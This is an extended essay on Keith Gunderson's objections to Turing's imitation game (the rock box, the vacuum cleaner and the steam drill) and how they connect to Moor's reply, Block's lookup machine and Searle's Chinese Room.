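# Keith Gunderson's place in later debates on Turing tests and AI understanding

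## Turing's imitation game and Gunderson's two objections

Keith Gunderson (died 2013) was a philosopher at the University of Minnesota who argued in 1964 that a machine could win Alan Turing's imitation game without thinking. Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, had described the game in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1950. Gunderson replied in the same journal with "The Imitation Game", which he reprinted in *Mentality and Machines* (1971, second edition 1985).

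### The game and what a win would show

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" but quickly replaced it, calling it "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would mean running something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. His replacement question was based on a game. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who questions both by teleprinter and has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, so he may claim to have long, fashionably cut hair if C asks about its length, while the woman tries to help C. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

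Later in the same paper a man plays B, and gender no longer matters to the game. Most later writers have ignored the gender element, as Saygin, Cicekli and Akman note in *Turing Test*, a survey of the first fifty years of the debate. The Turing test, as people now use the term, has one machine, one human being and an interrogator who must say which is the human. Shieber (2004), in the *Introduction* to his anthology, adds that a single round proves nothing, since blind guessing succeeds half the time. The interrogator has to play many rounds, and the machine passes if the interrogator does no better than chance. Separately, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats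 the percentage and the time limit as adjustable parts of the test.

Turing used typed messages to hide looks and voices because he wanted a sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities. The interrogator may otherwise raise almost any subject. In Turing's specimen exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, pauses for thirty seconds before adding 34957 to 70764 and getting a sum that is off by 100, and then finds a mate in one at chess.

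On one view, a machine that passes the test must be thinking, which makes passing a sufficient condition for thinking. Behaviourism, the view that having a mind consists in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways, leads naturally to this position, provided the test samples the right behaviour. A more modest view treats passing as evidence. It makes it more likely that the machine is thinking, but later facts can overturn that conclusion.

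It is not obvious which view Turing held. He conceded that a machine might think very differently from a person and so play badly, but added that this objection need not trouble us if a machine did play well. Neufeld and Finnestad (2020), in *Imitation Game*, take him to mean that the game is a sufficient test but not a necessary one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a weaker claim to him, that a machine's ability to converse with us would give us good grounds for supposing it has our kind of intelligence. If his remark about meaninglessness is taken at face value, he was replacing the question of whether machines can think, and a pass would not answer it.

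Philosophers have mostly kept asking the old question anyway. In *The Turing Test*, a review of Shieber's anthology, Rapaport sets out the argument that Shieber thinks they all tacitly assume. The premises are that humans are intelligent, that their conversation reveals it, and that anything is intelligent if its behaviour is of a kind that reveals intelligence and is indistinguishable from an intelligent agent's. A machine that passes the test converses indistinguishably from a human, so it would be intelligent. According to Rapaport, Gunderson disagrees with the third premise, the step from indistinguishable behaviour to intelligence.

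### The toe-stepping game

Gunderson made his case with a parody, summarized here from Saygin and colleagues. He asked "Can rocks imitate?" and then, closely copying Turing's wording, proposed replacing that question with a game. A man and a woman are again out of the interrogator's sight and hearing. The interrogator puts a foot through a small opening in the wall, and someone on the other side steps on the interrogator's toe. The interrogator must say which player is the woman from the feel of the step.

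Gunderson then replaced the man with a box containing a rock, with an electric eye trained across the opening. When a foot comes through on A's side, the eye triggers the release and the rock drops on the toe. Suppose the interrogator is wrong as often as when a man did the stepping. Gunderson argued that we would still have no reason to say that rocks imitate, because "part of what things do is how they do it". We would have learned only that somebody can rig a rock box to replace a person in the toe-stepping game.

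Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A rock box could do as well as a man in the toe-stepping game.
2. A rock box that did so would still not be imitating anyone.
3. So equal success in a game does not guarantee that the winner is doing what a human player does.
4. Thinking resembles imitating in this respect: whether something is doing it depends partly on how it produces its results.
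5. So equal success in Turing's game does not guarantee that a machine is thinking.

The first premise is easy to grant, perhaps too easy, because the box has one response to one stimulus, whereas a player in Turing's game must respond to whatever it is asked. Gunderson also held that Turing's game was too easy to pass. Shieber disagreed, citing the trouble computational linguists have had in getting machines to handle ordinary language (Rapaport reports the exchange). Shieber has a fair point about the game's difficulty, but it doesn't refute Gunderson's argument, whose conclusion is about what a win would guarantee. A player could win even a very hard game by the wrong means.

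Premise 2 looks secure. To imitate a woman's step is to fit one's own step to the way a woman steps, and the rock doesn't fit its fall to anything. If anyone is imitating, it is whoever chose the weight of the rock and the height of the drop. Richard Purtill made a similar point about computers in *Mind* in 1971, calling Turing's game "just a battle of wits between the questioner and the programmer" and the computer inessential. Saygin and colleagues accept "to an extent" that the game is such a battle, but they reject the claim that the computer is inessential, with some reason. The builder of the rock box knows exactly what it will do each time, whereas Turing explicitly wanted to admit machines whose engineers could not satisfactorily describe how they worked.

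The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Whether a verb applies can depend heavily on the method used or hardly at all. A person who copies the answers from the back of the book has not solved the equations, even though the answers are the same, whereas a kettle and a campfire both boil water despite working differently. The question is whether "think" is more like "solve" or "boil". Turing's concession about unfamiliar kinds of thinking suggests that a difference in method is not enough to disqualify a machine. Gunderson can accept this, because he needs only the weaker claim that *some* ways of producing good answers are not thinking, which is hard to deny. But the rock box example does not show which ways those are.

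A behaviourist has a better reply than simply denying premise 4. We may be sure that the rock box isn't imitating because it works by an electric eye, or because it can do nothing else. The box couldn't take a lighter step, or two steps and a pause, if asked, while a man who was really imitating a woman's step could adjust. On the second explanation, the box fails on behaviour that the toe-stepping game never tests. The example therefore doesn't show whether the problem is the box's inner workings or its tiny repertoire. To show that inner workings matter in themselves, one would need a machine with the wrong inner workings and a full repertoire.

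### The all-purpose vacuum cleaner

Gunderson's second argument is about repertoire. A salesman advertising the Swish 600 vacuum cleaner as "all-purpose" shows a customer how it sucks up bits of dust. The customer asks what else it can do. Astonished, the salesman replies that vacuum cleaners are for sucking up dust, and the Swish 600 does precisely that. The customer had taken the dust to be just an example, and wants to know about paper, straw and mud. The salesman insists that it is an example of what the machine does, because the machine sucks up dust.

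Gunderson thought that Turing was in the salesman's position. "Thinking", like "all-purpose", covers more than one capability, and Turing had only one to show. In steps:

1. To say that something thinks is to credit it with a range of different abilities.
2. Playing the imitation game well is one example of those abilities.
3. One example does not establish the range.
4. So playing the imitation game well does not establish that a machine thinks.

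John G. Stevenson attacked the second premise in "On the Imitation Game" (1976). He argued that success in the game is not just one more example, because a machine that plays well must be capable of various things. Gunderson had anticipated this objection in his article, suggesting that one might try to show that even all those things together amount to a narrow range of abilities, though Saygin and colleagues do not count this as a direct response. Stevenson doubted that this answer was enough, because the list of abilities would be impressive even if it did not cover everything connected with human thinking. He thought Gunderson was ignoring the specific character of the game.

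Stevenson seems right about this. When Turing's witness adds two numbers or finds the mating move, it is doing arithmetic or playing chess, not just talking about them. The game can require the witness to use any ability that people exercise in words or symbols. The Swish 600 demonstration would be a fair comparison only if the customer could tip anything that fitted through the hose onto the carpet, for as long as they liked.

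Gunderson's sketched answer has some force for abilities that a typed conversation cannot test. Turing allowed his witnesses to brag about their charms, strength or heroism, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". A machine could pass by talking sensibly about tying a knot or finding a face in a crowd without being able to do either. Whether that matters depends on the first premise, and on the range of abilities that thinking covers. If thinking includes perceiving and acting skilfully, a typed conversation leaves a good deal untested. If it means what Turing called the intellectual capacities, much less is left out. Neither the claim that thinking is a general ability nor the vacuum cleaner analogy settles which reading is right.

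Premise 3 is correct if "establish" means "guarantee". No finite set of demonstrations guarantees a general ability, even in people. An examiner who passes a medical student has seen only a few dozen answers. We trust such samples when the questions are varied and the candidate cannot predict them. So the vacuum cleaner example counts against treating a pass as sufficient for thinking, but it is a much weaker objection to treating a pass as evidence of thinking.

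### The steam drill

Gunderson concluded with John Henry, the railway worker of American folk song who raced a steam drill. The drill outlasted John Henry as a digger of tunnels, he wrote, but nobody should infer from this that the drill was muscular. What the contest proved was "that muscles were not needed for digging railway tunnels". (Saygin and colleagues give page 254 for the remark. The article runs from page 234 to page 245, so they have probably transposed the last two digits.)

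The steam drill remark makes a slightly different point from the rock box, because the drill really does dig, whereas the box does not really imitate. Applied to Turing's game, the comparison implies that a machine might really hold a conversation but need not do so by thinking, as people do. This credits the machine with more than the rock box comparison does, and it fits the possibility that some tasks we perform by thinking can be done in other ways.

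Gunderson's comparison treats thought as something like muscle, a kind of tissue that no one would expect to find in a steam drill, however well it dug. But the drill does exert force, just as John Henry does by different means, and its digging is excellent evidence of that. Someone who believes that thinking is a matter of what a process accomplishes will say that thought is like force. The drill example illustrates Gunderson's view well, but it gives no reason to accept that view to anyone who starts from the other one.

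### Moor's reply: a pass as revisable evidence

James Moor (1976), in *An Analysis of the Turing Test*, held that the test is significant if we interpret it inductively, as a source of evidence that a machine thinks. He rejected the idea that it defines intelligence, and he did not think a machine had to pass to count as intelligent. Saygin and colleagues write that for Moor the test provides a sufficient condition for *granting* intelligence to a computer, while Rapaport has him denying that it is a sufficient condition of intelligence. Both can be right, because a pass may be reason enough to conclude that a machine is intelligent even though that conclusion may still be false.

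Moor gave two reasons for thinking that the test provides good evidence. It can directly or indirectly test virtually all the activities we would count as evidence for thinking, and it encourages severe testing, since a machine could not pass through competence in a single activity, however complex. Both reasons are relevant to Gunderson's vacuum cleaner example. Moor allowed that behaviour outside the test might change our minds about a machine that had passed, but he denied that we need such behaviour before we can draw any conclusion.

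Moor drew the same distinction about inner workings. He accepted that facts about a computer's internal operation *might alter* a justified inference that it thinks, but argued that critics had not shown that we *need* those facts before we can make the inference. Our dealings with other people seem to support him, since we credit them with thoughts every day, almost always without examining their brains first.

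The distinction somewhat weakens the toe-stepping parody. Gunderson tells the reader about the electric eye before the first toe goes through the wall. An interrogator who knew nothing of rock boxes would reasonably conclude from a convincing step that a person had made it. Because that evidence is revisable, the interrogator could just as reasonably withdraw the conclusion after opening the box. The rock box shows that the inference can be wrong, which Moor had no need to deny, but it doesn't show that the inference was unreasonable.

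The Turing test differs, however, in that the interrogator already knows that one of the players is a machine, and the philosophical question arises only once we know which. Douglas Stalker made a related point in 1978. He argued that Moor's inference is an inference to an explanation, and that Moor had not shown that thinking was the best explanation of a computer's success. Stalker preferred a mechanical explanation that cites the computer's physical structure, its program and its surroundings. Moor replied the same year that the two explanations need not compete. A computer can be described at the level of physics, circuits or programs, and a description in terms of thought might be compatible with these and easier to understand. In Rapaport's summary of the reply, Moor adds that a purely mechanical explanation is also available for human beings, in terms of their nervous systems.

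That seems a good answer to Stalker, but Moor still has to explain which discoveries about the inside would count against thought, if the mere existence of a mechanism does not. The electric eye surely counts against imitation, and Moor's view needs some account of why. Without one, calling a judgment revisable doesn't tell us when to revise it. Other readings of the test also leave room for revision. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* points out that any interpretation on which a pass is not logically sufficient for intelligence can avoid calling an unintelligent winner intelligent.

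Gunderson and Moor disagree less than they first appear to. Moor can grant that part of what things do is how they do it, and Gunderson's examples do not rule out treating a passed test as evidence of thinking. But neither his rock box nor his steam drill example shows which inner workings would disqualify a machine that could talk about anything. Ned Block took up that case in 1981 with an imagined machine that finds each reply in a stored list.

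## Ned Block's lookup machine and how surveys connect it to Gunderson

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block defended the view, which he called psychologism, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it. If this view is true, two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances while one was fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. Block used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, so his question is close to Turing's and Gunderson's.

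Psychologism implies only that *at least one* kind of processing cannot amount to intelligence, so a single clear example would prove it. It can sound like a prejudice in favour of human brains, but it allows for intelligent minds that work differently from ours. Block imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours, as if another team of engineers had made a different series of design choices. Block thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent.

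### The strengthened test

Before attacking the Turing test, Block revised it to remove the human judge, who might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or be fooled by a simple program such as Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist of 1966. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without relying on the idea of intelligence.

He also replaced the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so. A paralysed person, or a clever one who has decided to play dumb, may have no disposition to reply sensibly but still has the capacity. The resulting "neo-Turing Test conception" defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, so it no longer matters whether an interrogator thinks of good questions.

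This version survives the usual counterexamples to behaviourism. A perfect actor can pretend to be in pain, so pain behaviour does not guarantee pain. But it is hard to see how anyone could pretend to be intelligent in every possible conversation without being intelligent, so Block needed a counterexample in which something with no mind produces the same behaviour.

### How the machine replies

The lookup machine works like this:

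1. The test lasts an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite.
2. A very large team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one party's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
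4. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
5. The machine goes on in this way until the hour is up.

Because the machine matches the whole conversation so far, it can answer a question like "Why do you say that?", which depends on what came before. In a smaller version, the programmers store a tree with one reply to each possible opening remark, one to each remark that could follow that reply, and so on. This one-reply version is already in the 1981 paper, though Saygin and colleagues present it as a later revision from a 1995 paper, in which the aunt's name is Bubbles.

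Block's argument has five steps:

1. The machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything the interrogator types.
2. If the neo-Turing Test conception is true, anything with that capacity is intelligent.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. So the neo-Turing Test conception is false.
5. An intelligent being could have the same capacity, so the difference between it and the machine must lie in how they produce their replies. Psychologism is therefore true.

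Most of the dispute is about step 3. Block wrote that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it exhibits belongs to the programmers. If it makes a good pun, one of them had already thought of that pun as the next line of that conversation. He denied that every program merely displays its programmer's intelligence. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would be using its own intelligence, just as we use ours even though our parents helped produce it.

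In a footnote, Block wrote that he would call the machine unintelligent even if its recorded conversations had come into existence through a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort". His basic objection is therefore not that the machine borrows its programmers' intelligence. He thought it lacked a certain "richness", which he admitted he could not define. He defended this by saying that we can reject a definition of life on which paper clips are alive without having a theory of life. That defense is fair if everyone agrees that the machine is unintelligent, as they agree that paper clips are not alive.

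Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had described such a machine in 1956, in their preface to *Automata Studies*. They pointed out that a machine with a stored response to every possible input could satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without doing what we ordinarily call thinking. They concluded that a definition of thinking must take account of "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses", so the general point about process was in print eight years before Gunderson's article. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, credits McCarthy with the first mention of the idea and Block with the first thorough analysis.

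### The size of the table

If the interrogator can choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn and the conversation lasts ten turns, the tree needs 1,000 replies for the first turn, 1,000 × 1,000 for the second, and 1,000<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>, for the tenth. The first nine turns add only about 0.1 per cent to that. A machine that recorded a billion replies a second would need about 30 trillion years to record them all, more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

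Real conversation offers far more choice. Block considered a rough estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation of 100 sentences, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> strings. McDermott limited the judge mostly to the 10,000 most common words, with no more than 85 words per turn, and still got about 10<sup>367</sup> possible inputs for a single turn. For 50 exchanges, his 2013 draft gives a tree of about 10<sup>17,500</sup> nodes, though 10<sup>367</sup> inputs per turn would give 10<sup>18,350</sup>. The published version of 2014 has about 10<sup>22,278</sup>, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. The observable universe has a volume of only about 10<sup>185</sup> cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is vastly smaller than an atomic nucleus, so no one could build a table of any of these sizes.

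Block replied that he needed the machine to be logically possible, not feasible. If "intelligent" simply *means* "able to reply sensibly to anything", then even an imaginary unintelligent machine with that ability refutes the definition. This seems right as a reply to a claim about meaning. His suggestion that some variant might be physically possible after all is weaker. He proposed that such a machine might exist in a region where matter is infinitely divisible, or might work with an 850-word vocabulary and some of Weizenbaum's tricks. McDermott objects to the tricks. If the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and asks for the name later, a programmer could save space by storing the name once instead of growing a separate subtree for every possible name. But a program that saves enough space to exist will need a great many such devices, and it will then be much less obvious that the program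 is unintelligent.

Shieber went further in *There can be no Turing-Test-passing memorizing machines* (2014), where he considered how long a test such a machine could pass if it had to obey the laws of physics. He worked from the capacity of space-time to store and transmit information. His *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the answer as no more than a few seconds.

The table's impossibility matters if passing the test is meant to be evidence of intelligence, because an interrogator who has had an hour's good conversation with a machine can rule out a complete lookup table as the explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers a stronger conclusion, that passing might guarantee intelligence in our universe even if it does not in every conceivable one, but notes that ruling out giant tables does not rule out every other unintelligent way of passing. Shieber (2007)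 observes in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that philosophers conventionally regard the test as hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition for intelligence, yet it would seem merely ornery to deny intelligence to a machine that really passed a full test.

### The rock box and the lookup machine

Gunderson and Block both held that what a system is doing depends partly on how it does it. Gunderson's rock box, from the toe-stepping game, would be easy to build, but a defender of Turing can call the comparison unfair because the box does only one thing. Block's machine avoids that objection because it can handle every conversation, but nobody could build it.

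Block's example fills the gap in Gunderson's argument. A behaviourist can attribute the rock box's failure to its tiny repertoire. But the lookup machine is stipulated to have the full conversational repertoire of an intelligent person, so if it isn't intelligent, the reason must lie in its internal workings.

Block's argument also bears on Gunderson's example of the all-purpose vacuum cleaner. The natural response to the dissatisfied customer is to demonstrate more abilities, which for a machine said to think would mean testing how it sees and acts as well as how it talks. Block argued that this would not help in principle. An intelligent being could have senses that, like a camera, register only a finite number of inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a response to every sequence of them. Philosophers now often call the resulting robot Blockhead. If Block is right,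 passing a behavioural test, however broad, cannot guarantee intelligence. In that case, Gunderson's complaint that Turing had only one example matters less than his point about method.

### Is the machine unintelligent?

Richardson replied to Block in 1982. According to Saygin and colleagues, he doubted that the machine could imitate human conversation, because people constantly understand and produce sentences that are new to them and adapt to changes of topic. He concluded that a brain must contain a program for building an unlimited set of sentences from a finite list of words, and that no team could write down all those sentences. He added that if the list-searcher did satisfy Block's conception, "the test is too weak".

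The point about new sentences does not work against a complete table, which includes even sentences nobody has ever typed, as long as someone could type them within the hour. Block had already dealt with unlimited conversation in 1981 by pointing out that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years. He "cheerfully" conceded that people probably have, in some such sense, an unlimited capacity that the machine lacks, since they could go on indefinitely if we ignored death, boredom and the limits of memory. But spelling out that sense requires distinguishing the mechanisms of language from those of memory and motivation, and a behaviourist cannot use those distinctions. Richardson's last remark sounds more like agreement than criticism.

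Daniel Dennett raised a better objection when Block presented an earlier version of the paper in 1978. Researchers in artificial intelligence could define intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly *without an exponential explosion of search*, which excludes the giant table. Block answered that this concedes the point to psychologism, since the new clause is a condition on internal processing. He also tried to show that the clause would not exclude every unintelligent machine. His example was a computer that works out your replies by calculating how every particle in your body moves. He said only that this machine was "arguably" unintelligent. His caution was justified, because the machine's processing is far from elementary and its lack of intelligence is less obvious than a toaster's.

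McDermott attacks step 3. He thinks people find the machine stupid because they look at the simple program that does the searching when they should look at the whole table. He imagines that cognitive scientists one day write a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside whether it has conscious experience. If the program runs for only an hour, it can pass through only a finite number of states. A programmer could then use automatic, behaviour-preserving transformations to expand it into a table of everything it would say, without a team of writers. McDermott concludes that the table would be as intelligent as the original program, though limited to an hour of conversation, and that we should credit it with whatever mental states we would credit to the program.

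This at least shows that a table need not be a store of other people's remarks. But the conclusion depends on the assumption that transformations which preserve behaviour also preserve intelligence, which psychologism denies. A programmer can replace a routine that multiplies 7 by 8 with the stored answer 56. The output is the same, but the new program no longer multiplies. Block could say that expanding the Bertha program into a table removes her thinking in the same way, and that any thinking there was went into making the table.

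McDermott also rules out a table written by people. He imagines actors who record replies one turn ahead of the judge, then two turns ahead, and so on until they have recorded the whole tree. He argues that however far ahead they record, the machine is still relaying the actors' thoughts with a delay, so it should not be eligible for the test. But the judge could not discover this from the replies. Someone would have to find out how the machine got them, which rather supports Block.

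The Stanford Encyclopedia is less definite than Block that the machine is mindless. It notes that Blockhead processes information, though perhaps inefficiently, and suggests that this and its behaviour together might justify crediting it with "some level of intelligence". In one of Block's examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, a method he found in a comic book. His brilliant play is no evidence of how clever he is. Jones still has a mind, though, and the encyclopedia's suggestion might be true of the machine. If it is, Block would have to give up the claim that the machine is "not at all intelligent", but he could still say that it is far less intelligent than a person who gives the same replies.

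### Who cites Gunderson

Block never mentions Gunderson's arguments in the text or notes of his paper. The bibliography of a web version made in 2002 lists "The Imitation Game", but it also lists works by Descartes and John Donne that Block does not cite. Someone probably compiled this list for Shieber's anthology, since Shieber started converting the file, and the file refers to Turing's and Searle's articles as being in "this volume". Block does cite an essay by Hilary Putnam from a 1975 collection that Gunderson edited, so he may well have known who Gunderson was, but that is not evidence that he took anything from Gunderson's rock box.

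Later surveys linked Gunderson to Block. Saygin and colleagues give Gunderson his own subsection and call his point about how things are done "similar to" Block's argument for psychologism. They promise to expand on this in their section on Block, but don't mention Gunderson there. Elsewhere they list both men, with Paul Schweizer, among those who think a machine's internal processing matters to whether we should call it intelligent. They treat Block as the more important of the two. In their history, critics raised the anti-behaviourist argument before the 1980s without really unsettling anyone, and the strong versions came from Block and from Searle, with his Chinese Room.

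In a 2020 article in *Minds and Machines*, Neufeld and Finnestad place Gunderson's "toe-stepping machine" and Block's "Aunt Bertha machine" in one family of objections, which they trace to Shannon and McCarthy. This grouping is reasonable if the family consists of arguments that something could succeed by the wrong means. It fits less well if each member must store a response to every input, since Gunderson's rock box has only one response. McDermott leaves Gunderson out when he calls the lookup table the only argument ever made against the test's sufficiency, apart from arguments that cognitive science is impossible. Gunderson had made two others, and neither depends on cognitive science being impossible.

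The Stanford Encyclopedia treats Gunderson and Block separately. It uses Blockhead as the standard objection to treating the test as a logically sufficient condition. It mentions Gunderson in the introduction, as an early example of someone who saw Descartes as a forerunner of Turing, and again much later, under the heading "The Turing Test is Too Narrow". There the entry reports his claim that a machine might win for reasons other than intelligence, but it focuses on the vacuum cleaner and omits the rock box. Its bibliography leaves out the article in *Mind*. The only Gunderson item listed for 1964 is a different paper, on Descartes and La Mettrie, so a reader looking for the source of the vacuum cleaner example will find the wrong paper.

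The encyclopedia's reply is close to Stevenson's, that a good player of the game must have many abilities. It adds that a machine startlingly good at the game but unable to do well at anything else is "inconceivable". That is hard to accept given Block's original machine, which converses by typing. It would answer a sum correctly because somebody had stored the answer at that point in that conversation, and it would have no skill in arithmetic to apply elsewhere. The same entry's discussion of Blockhead accepts that a machine of this general kind certainly seems conceivable.

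## Searle's Chinese Room and Gunderson's own view of consciousness

Block called his lookup machine unintelligent because its processing was so simple, which left open whether a computer with a better program could think. The Berkeley philosopher John Searle had already argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good its answers are.

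### The man in the room

Searle argued against what he called "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats computers as tools for studying the mind. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a reader who was asked would answer no. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

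Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself, in a language he doesn't know. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him a second batch and then a third, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the three batches a script, a story and a set of questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, and as good as those he gives to questions about English stories. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese.

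The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes the core of the argument roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The first premise follows from what strong AI means. If running the right program is enough for understanding, it shouldn't matter whether a computer or a person runs it. The second premise rests on the thought experiment, and it is hard to deny as a claim about Searle himself. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood French less well than English and German less well than French. But he understood no Chinese at all, and following rules about the shapes of symbols would not change that.

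The person in the room knows what the English words mean but not what the Chinese ones mean. Searle connected this knowledge with intentionality, the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, whereas a vague anxiety may not be about anything. The symbols in the room are about hamburgers only for the people outside. In Searle's terms, a program has syntax, or rules for handling symbols by their form, but no semantics, which would connect the symbols with what they stand for. He thought we speak metaphorically when we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, extending our own intentionality to our tools. He would presumably have said the same about the electric eye in Gunderson's rock box.

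### Could the whole room understand?

The best-known objection is the systems reply. It holds that the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, may understand Chinese.

Searle answered by supposing that he memorizes the rules and symbols, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. Everything in the system is now in him, but he still doesn't know that the story is about hamburgers. He concluded that the system can't understand Chinese either, because it is "just a part of him". He also objected that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand things too, since we can describe a stomach as processing information and running a program.

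The step from the man's not understanding Chinese to the system's not understanding it is weaker than it looks, because a part of a person may do something that the person can't. The Chinese Room entry reports Jack Copeland's example of modules in the brain that solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls, though most cricketers could not solve one on paper. David Cole and Block both compared the memorized system to a case of multiple personality. Cole also asked what would happen if the questioners moved on from restaurants to "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" If the answers in Chinese expressed anybody's memories and tastes, they would be somebody else's, not Searle's.

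So Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether running the program has produced understanding somewhere, but the systems reply gives no reason to think that it has. Searle complained that the reply "simply begs the question", since the only reason for believing in a second mind was that the room ran a program and answered like a Chinese speaker, and he was disputing that kind of reason. His complaint seems fair against anyone who claims to know that the room understands, but it doesn't show that no program could be enough for understanding.

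Other critics tried to improve the machine. One suggestion was to put the computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, which would partly meet Gunderson's complaint that Turing had only one example of what thinking things can do. Searle rejected this because he could handle the symbols in the room without knowing that some came from the camera and others moved the legs. Another suggestion was to simulate every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man doing this by turning valves on an elaborate set of water pipes, and found no understanding in the man, the pipes or the two together.

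### The wider target

The water pipes example is also an objection to functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a pain because of its causal role, whatever material plays that role. The Chinese Room entry compares mental states to a doorstop, which is a doorstop because of what it does. One attraction of functionalism is that it allows extraterrestrials with quite different bodies to share our mental states. In computational functionalism, the important roles are in processing information, so the right program would reproduce them on any machine that could run it.

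Searle thought this was absurd. The same program could run on water pipes, or on a computer built from toilet paper and small stones, and he called these "the wrong kind of stuff". In his view, brains produce intentionality through their physical and chemical powers, and a program captures only the form of what they do. He compared this to simulating a fire, which doesn't burn down the neighbourhood. He allowed that Martians with a different chemistry might have minds, and called this an empirical question.

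Grover Maxwell, who like Gunderson was at the University of Minnesota, welcomed the argument. In *Intentionality: Hardware, not software*, Maxwell (1980) held that it exposed functionalism as eliminating the mental while claiming to explain it. He admitted he was assuming that intentional states are conscious, and quoted Searle's belief, from another paper, that "only beings capable of conscious states" can have them, which Searle had said he didn't know how to demonstrate. Another commentary, printed just before Maxwell's, raised the question of how Searle could ever recognize a silicon mind without an abstract description of what it had in common with ours. This is a serious difficulty because Searle never specified which of the brain's powers matter, so his view gives us no way to tell which other materials might have them.

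### Is it an argument about the test?

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the Turing test separates two claims that people often confuse: that the imitation game is a good test for intelligence, and that a suitably programmed computer could pass it. Gunderson's 1964 argument concerns the first, since he supposes that a machine wins the game and denies that we may infer from this that it thinks. The entry puts Searle's argument under the second.

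This seems odd, because Searle also supposes that the computer passes, but denies that it would understand. Later the same entry describes his conclusion more accurately, as the claim that no programmed computer can think. It argues that the test could still be a good one if this is true, because perhaps no computer could ever pass it in the actual world. In that case the test would never lead us to judge a computer intelligent by mistake, and Searle would have refuted only Turing's confidence that computers would someday pass.

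The defence works if the test is meant to provide good evidence in the world as it is, but not if passing is meant to be logically sufficient for intelligence, since one possible counterexample is then enough to refute the claim, as it was for Block. The defence also depends on computers continuing to fail, because if a programmed computer passes and Searle is right about programs, the test has produced the wrong result.

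No person could do the computer's job at conversational speed, but this makes little difference. The Turing test entry quotes the physicist Frank Tipler's estimate that a person consulting a brain's worth of information in 100 million books within 100 seconds would need the output of 300 million large nuclear power plants to move the books. But a computer could run the program without moving any books, and Searle's man could work more slowly.

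Searle called the adequacy of the Turing test "one of the points at issue". His example was supposed to show that two systems could both pass although only one understood. He still accepted behaviour as evidence. If a robot behaved just like a person, he said, we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with intentionality, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we should change our minds if we learned that a formal program accounted for the behaviour. Moor similarly treats a pass as revisable evidence. But everyone in the debate about the Turing test already knows that the machine is running a program, so for Searle the evidence is worthless from the start. His argument therefore bears on both claims, and the encyclopedia is wrong to file it under the second alone.

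### How far Gunderson anticipated Searle

Gunderson and Searle both denied that matching a person's performance is enough. But Gunderson's point about method allows for a computer that does things in the right way because it has the right program, a possibility Searle ruled out. Searle wrote that machines' ability to produce the same outputs on different formal principles was "not the point at all", because a person could follow whatever principles a programmer chose without understanding anything.

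Block's position shows that a philosopher can accept Gunderson's point about method and still reject the Chinese Room argument. He thought that internal processing matters to intelligence, yet the Chinese Room entry lists him among the first to argue for the systems reply.

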